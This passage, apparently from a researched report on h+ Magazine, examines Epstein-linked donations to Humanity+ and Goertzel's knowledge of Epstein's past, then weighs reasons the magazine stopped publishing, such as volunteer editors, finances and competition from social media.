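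Humanity+ defended the 2018 gift by saying that Gratitude America had not put Epstein's name on it, that the money was for AI research and education, and that Humanity+ had known nothing of his "horrific alleged criminal activity". The defence is incomplete because Goertzel, who chaired Humanity+ around the time of the gift, had known since 2008 that Epstein had been to jail. He says he believed Epstein's story that political enemies had framed him, and regrets not checking it. But major newspapers had covered the case in 2008, as Vashon Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) points out, and one report described a police account involving a 14-year-old girl. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

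None of these accounts connects the money with h+ Magazine. The 2011 donation paid for programmers, and Humanity+ may have passed on the 2018 gift almost at once. Cause IQ lists an undated grant of $99,418 from Humanity+ to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for AI research. The amount is $582 less than the gift, but without a date the link is a guess. Goertzel edited the magazine in early 2012, during the period of the Hong Kong funding, but that overlap is not evidence that Epstein's money supported his editing.

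### Why publication may have stopped

Neither Humanity+ nor Rothman is known to have explained the decline. The best-supported explanation is that the magazine relied on volunteers. Humanity+ reported no wages for ordinary staff for the three years to June 2019, so it was not employing a salaried editor. It could have paid a freelance editor, whose fees would fall under other expenses. Rothman's standing request for articles did not mention payment, and he had other work. An unpaid editor can leave or lose interest, and Humanity+ had no salary to offer a replacement.

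This would have mattered more if the magazine depended on one person. Anarchivism names a series of chief editors and no deputies, which suggests that each editor did most of the commissioning and publishing. But the magazine had survived several changes of editor before Rothman, so his departure alone would not explain why it stopped. A successor must also have been harder to find, or Humanity+ less interested in looking for one.

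Lack of money is a less convincing cause. Humanity+ may have been nearly broke in mid-2016, but it had a six-figure surplus a year later, and a website that runs on volunteers costs little. The large grants would not have helped much if donors had reserved them for other projects. Still, Humanity+ found time and money for summits and videos in years when its finances were poor, so its priorities probably mattered more than lack of money.

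Competition from social media and other futurist websites may have contributed to the decline, but there are no readership figures to test this. In 2015, the writers the magazine needed could reach transhumanists through a personal blog or Facebook without waiting for an editor. The wider movement had also become less visible. *Whatever happened to transhumanism?* (2022), on the bioethics news site BioEdge, summarised an essay by the transhumanist writer George Dvorsky, who thought the movement's "piercing roar" had faded to background noise because its ideas had become normal. If he was right, general news outlets were now covering subjects that had once needed a specialist magazine. But Dvorsky was writing seven years after h+ Magazine's last firmly dated article, so the magazine may have declined before the movement did.
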